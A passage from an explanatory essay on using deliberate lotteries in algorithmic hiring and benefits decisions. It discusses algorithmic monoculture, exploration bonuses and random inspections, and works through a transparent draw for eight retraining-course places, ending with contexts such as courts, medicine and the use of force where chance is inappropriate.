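The losses in their examples can be small. In one example with two firms, the total quality of the people hired fell by about 4%, and in another with three firms, each firm's average result fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. But they can also construct cases in which the total value of the hires turns from positive to negative.

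They apply the same idea to a single hiring committee. If it needs two people, it may do better to hire its first choice, then meet again and rank the remaining candidates afresh. Rerunning a model would help less, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

### Replies in defence of a shared algorithm

Raghavan has since questioned how much these dangers matter. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that with 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. The runner-up at one firm may be the first choice at the next. In the earlier simulation of 20 employers using language models, about a fifth of applicants got no interviews, but this doesn't mean fewer people would have got jobs.

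A shared algorithm could still leave the same people out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent performance, and that separate algorithms can exclude the same person repeatedly too. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B still has no job.

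That reply offers little to people an algorithm marks down for something that never changes about them. Hedden and Raghavan themselves mention Kyle Behm, who kept getting rejected and eventually learned that every firm he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm. It had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

They also argue that a shared system need not be deterministic. An employer can get random variation from one system as well as from many, and a single shared system can use Creel and Hellman's remedy of choosing between models at random. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much harm a fixed shared algorithm does than about the remedy.

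They also reply that giving more people some chance isn't necessarily fairer. Suppose two candidates' merits call for chances of 90% and 10%. Always choosing the first differs from those chances by 10 percentage points, while tossing a coin differs by 40. This is a good argument against lotteries that ignore real differences in merit. It doesn't apply to the 16 people competing for the course, because with two equal candidates, always choosing the same one is off by 50 points and a coin toss gives each the right chance.

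Hedden and Raghavan propose pooling the separate judgments into one shared system to counter the loss of quality. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a system that averaged every firm's estimates chose the best people, with separate algorithms close behind and an ordinary shared algorithm last. They concede that collecting that many judgments may be impractical. They also expect competition to limit the loss, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks.

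### Learning about people the system would reject

An employer that interviews only top-scoring applicants never learns whether it was wrong about the others. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared algorithm. If a good type of candidate happens to do badly in the first few trials, everyone stops trying that type, and nobody discovers the mistake.

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman tested a remedy using recruitment data from a large American company. One algorithm learned from past hiring data and then stayed fixed, while another kept updating as new results came in, as MIT Sloan explains. A third added a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's score. Suppose the company has hired 12% of 5,000 past interviewees who resembled one applicant, and 10% of 20 who resembled another. The first group's true rate is unlikely to be above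 13%, but the second's could be as high as 23%, so the third algorithm would interview the second applicant.

With the bonus, the algorithm chose interviewees whom the company was more likely to hire. Hedden and Raghavan note that it also chose a more diverse group than algorithms that ranked people only by estimated quality. In another test, Li and colleagues found that algorithms with this kind of bonus learned more effectively about simulated changes in applicants' quality over time. But hiring rates don't measure how well people later did the job.

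The bonus isn't a lottery, because two identical applicants get the same score. A lottery is a cruder way to learn, but unlike the bonus, it gives an unbiased estimate of how many good people the system misses, because the employer interviews rejected applicants chosen at random. This takes many interviews. If the employer would hire one in 20 of these applicants, an office that set aside one interview in each competition would find someone to hire this way about once every 20 competitions. A company that interviews thousands of people a year could learn much faster.

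### Inspections and gaming

Random inspection works because nobody can predict it. If the benefits office checked medical letters only for claims above a certain value, a dishonest adviser could keep every claim just below it. Suppose the office instead phones the doctor about a random 5% of letters. One false letter will usually get through, but if an adviser sends 100, the office has a 99.4% chance of checking at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The office can therefore deter repeated fraud without threatening severe penalties for a single mistake. The check shouldn't count against the claimant or delay payment for long.

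Randomly choosing between several models for each decision can also make gaming harder, because a phrase that raises one model's score may have no effect on another's. Hedden and Raghavan note that averaging the models' scores has a similar effect, since a trick that works on one model moves the average only a little, while a real improvement raises every score. Averaging is better for the course because it makes gaming harder without adding luck.

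As with rewording a claim, anyone who can keep trying will probably win eventually, so a lottery must limit each person to one entry. Nobody can enforce that limit across separate employers, so people with the time and money to send more applications get more entries.

### The draw for eight places

For the retraining course, the office first gives places to the 12 clear winners. Staff then read the other 16 applications to check for a relevant difference that the model missed, such as a course requirement that someone doesn't meet. If they find none, each of the 16 gets an equal chance at the last eight places:

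chance of a place = 8/16 = 50%

The office could instead rank the 16 by tiny differences in their average scores, but that would treat random differences as merit. It might also reject the same people every time. If the office runs the course four times and someone is in a similar tie each time, they would have only a 1 in 16 chance of losing all four lotteries.

To run the draw, the office publishes a numbered list of the 16, using codes instead of names, and names the published software that will shuffle it. The software takes its starting number from the next day's national lottery result, and the first eight people on the shuffled list get places. Because the office settles all of this before the lottery is drawn, staff can't choose the winners, and anyone can repeat the shuffle afterwards. In its letter to the losers, the office can explain that each of them tied with 15 others and had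 a one in two chance.

Some people will still object. *The equality of lotteries* (Saunders, 2008) defends school lotteries after one in Brighton and Hove, England, caused considerable public anger. The office can answer such anger more easily if it has published a good reason for treating the candidates as equal.

A harder objection is that the applicant ranked 29th gets no chance, though they may be nearly as deserving as the one ranked 28th. The office could give each person a chance in proportion to how often they made the top 20 across runs, as Jain and colleagues do with their 11 models. That would make the cutoff less abrupt, but the odds would also depend on anything irrelevant that affects the model, including wording and names. If everyone in the draw has an equal chance, these factors can still affect who enters it but not who wins.

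### Why the model's own variation is a poor lottery

The model's verdicts on the 16 already vary from run to run, but this variation is a poor replacement for a deliberate lottery because the office doesn't know the odds, and they may differ between people. One applicant might win a place on 60% of runs and an equally deserving one on 40% because of a name or a turn of phrase. Saunders argues for an artificial lottery over a "natural" one when there is reason to suspect that the natural one is biased. Jain and colleagues similarly reject human inconsistency as a substitute for deliberate randomization, because social prejudice can concentrate the bad luck on particular groups.

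The model's variation also can't guarantee the right number of winners. If it accepted each of the 16 independently with a 50% chance, it would fill exactly eight places only about 20% of the time. Staff could also rerun it until a friend won. And unlike the lottery letter, the model's written reasons would make a lucky result look like a judgment of merit.

The variation is still useful for finding ties, which the office can then settle with a separate draw.

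### Where chance is out of place

Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their argument. Defendants don't compete for a limited number of acquittals, so a court has to decide each case on its own evidence. It can't use a lottery to settle doubt about guilt, though it can assign judges at random to stop lawyers from choosing a friendly one. The same reasoning rules out a lottery for the office's 800 coin-toss benefit claims.

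Medical need usually outweighs the fairness of a lottery. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He thinks only a coin toss would be fair, but that one should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. An emergency department should likewise treat the patient in greater danger first. When patients have equally strong claims to a scarce treatment, a lottery can be right, and hospitals used lotteries for some COVID-19 treatments.

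Chance has even less place in a decision to use force. The decision doesn't share out a scarce good, and a person in a targeted vehicle gains nothing from having had a fair chance of survival. A commander can randomize patrol routes to keep the enemy from predicting them, but can't use chance to decide whether a target is lawful.
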